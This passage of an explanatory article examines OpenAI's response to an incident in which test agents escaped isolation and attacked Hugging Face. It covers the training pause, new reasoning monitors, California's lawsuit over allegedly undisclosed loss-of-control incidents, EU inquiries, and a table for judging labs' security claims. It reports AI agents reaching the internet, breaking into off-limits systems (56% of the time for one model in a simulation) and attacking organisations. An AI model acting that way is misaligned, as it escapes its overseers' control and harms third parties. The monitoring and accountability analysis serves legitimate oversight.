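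Others wanted more information sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions two days after the announcement because the company was still investigating. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

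OpenAI's August report is evidence against some of that criticism. It includes embarrassing details, such as the warnings that staff missed, which OpenAI would probably have left out of a publicity exercise.

### The pause and the new controls

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of the work on Astra, for two weeks, then resumed smaller projects under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until August 28, two days after publishing its report. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and says these measures came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

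The new controls include stronger isolation for code that models write and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so if an alert had gone off early, a pause half an hour later could have prevented most of it.

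OpenAI also trained Astra to stay within its task. In a simulation based on the hardest problems from the July test, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation after the incident and knew which behaviour it was looking for. The company says future incidents may look different.

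In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) describes this as an admission that the old framework was out of date. On November 16, OpenAI said that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026).

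### California's suit and the European inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the same day. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented. Both descriptions could be accurate, since nobody had seen agents carry out an attack like this one, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before.

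The two sides also disagree about who discovered the problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert came first and it then notified Hugging Face. A court may have to settle this, and the answer will bear on whether the monitoring worked at all.

Xinhua reports a more serious allegation, that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Mills puts the number of undisclosed incidents higher, at 80 or more. These are claims in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them.

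Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which deals with harm to rights a community shares. He argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security deceived the public. His argument gives every AI company a reason to promise only what it can demonstrate.

The suit seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company much more.

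OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic has disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. But his reply does not answer the complaint that OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents.

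The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

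Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg article cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems easier to defend for OpenAI's experimental model, which the company never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

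### What a security budget leaves out

The Hugging Face incident supports the critics' main objection, that spending is an input and does not guarantee security. OpenAI says that before July it had "invested substantially" in monitoring its models' reasoning. The monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests where they were needed. Doubling the budget for better monitors would not have helped if OpenAI had still failed to switch them on for those tests.

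Few companies publish what they spend on security, so outsiders cannot check even the amount. Publishing a yearly total would hardly help a thief, unlike describing the defences. But the total would be hard to interpret, because a company could include anything from guards at a data centre to the computing power for its classifiers. The public would also need to know how much of it goes to protecting users, how much to protecting other people and how much to protecting the company's own secrets.

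Even perfect security would not make an assistant safe. At least eight US states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. These alleged harms can occur without a hacker or a stolen password. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model.

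OpenAI defends the spending by arguing that preventing further incidents "will require sustained investment" in controlling AI systems as well as in security. This is a fair answer to claims that the money is wasted, since isolated test environments and round-the-clock monitoring are expensive. The pause is better evidence of commitment than a budget because it delayed the work OpenAI most wanted to do while its rivals could continue. However, OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

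### How to judge a company's claim

| What the company claims | What would show it | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| "We invest heavily in security" | Yearly sums, divided between users, the public and trade secrets | Very few figures, and none in OpenAI's statement on connected data |
| "We protect our model weights" | An outside audit against RAND's levels, and the number of people with access | General lists of measures |
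| "Your connected mail and files are secure" | Attack success rates for the whole product against outsiders who adapt | Some rates, mostly from company tests, and OpenAI's own warnings about certain features |
| "We test dangerous models in isolation" | Regular escape attempts by outsiders, and a count of every escape | OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the 2026 incidents, with a dispute over how many OpenAI left out |
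| "Our monitors catch misbehaviour" | The share of planted misbehaviour they catch, the time it takes to stop it, and a list of activities they don't cover | OpenAI's tests after the event, and its 30-minute rule |
| "We report incidents promptly" | Dates of discovery, notification and publication that the victim confirms | A detailed timeline from OpenAI, which California disputes in part |
| "Independent experts check our work" | Full access, freedom to publish, and a scope that includes the company's response | METR's terms, which let OpenAI remove information and excluded its response |
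| "We will slow down if safeguards fall short" | Conditions for stopping and restarting, published in advance, with an outsider to confirm that the company met them | One two-week pause and a longer delay to a large training run, both of which OpenAI ended on its own judgement |
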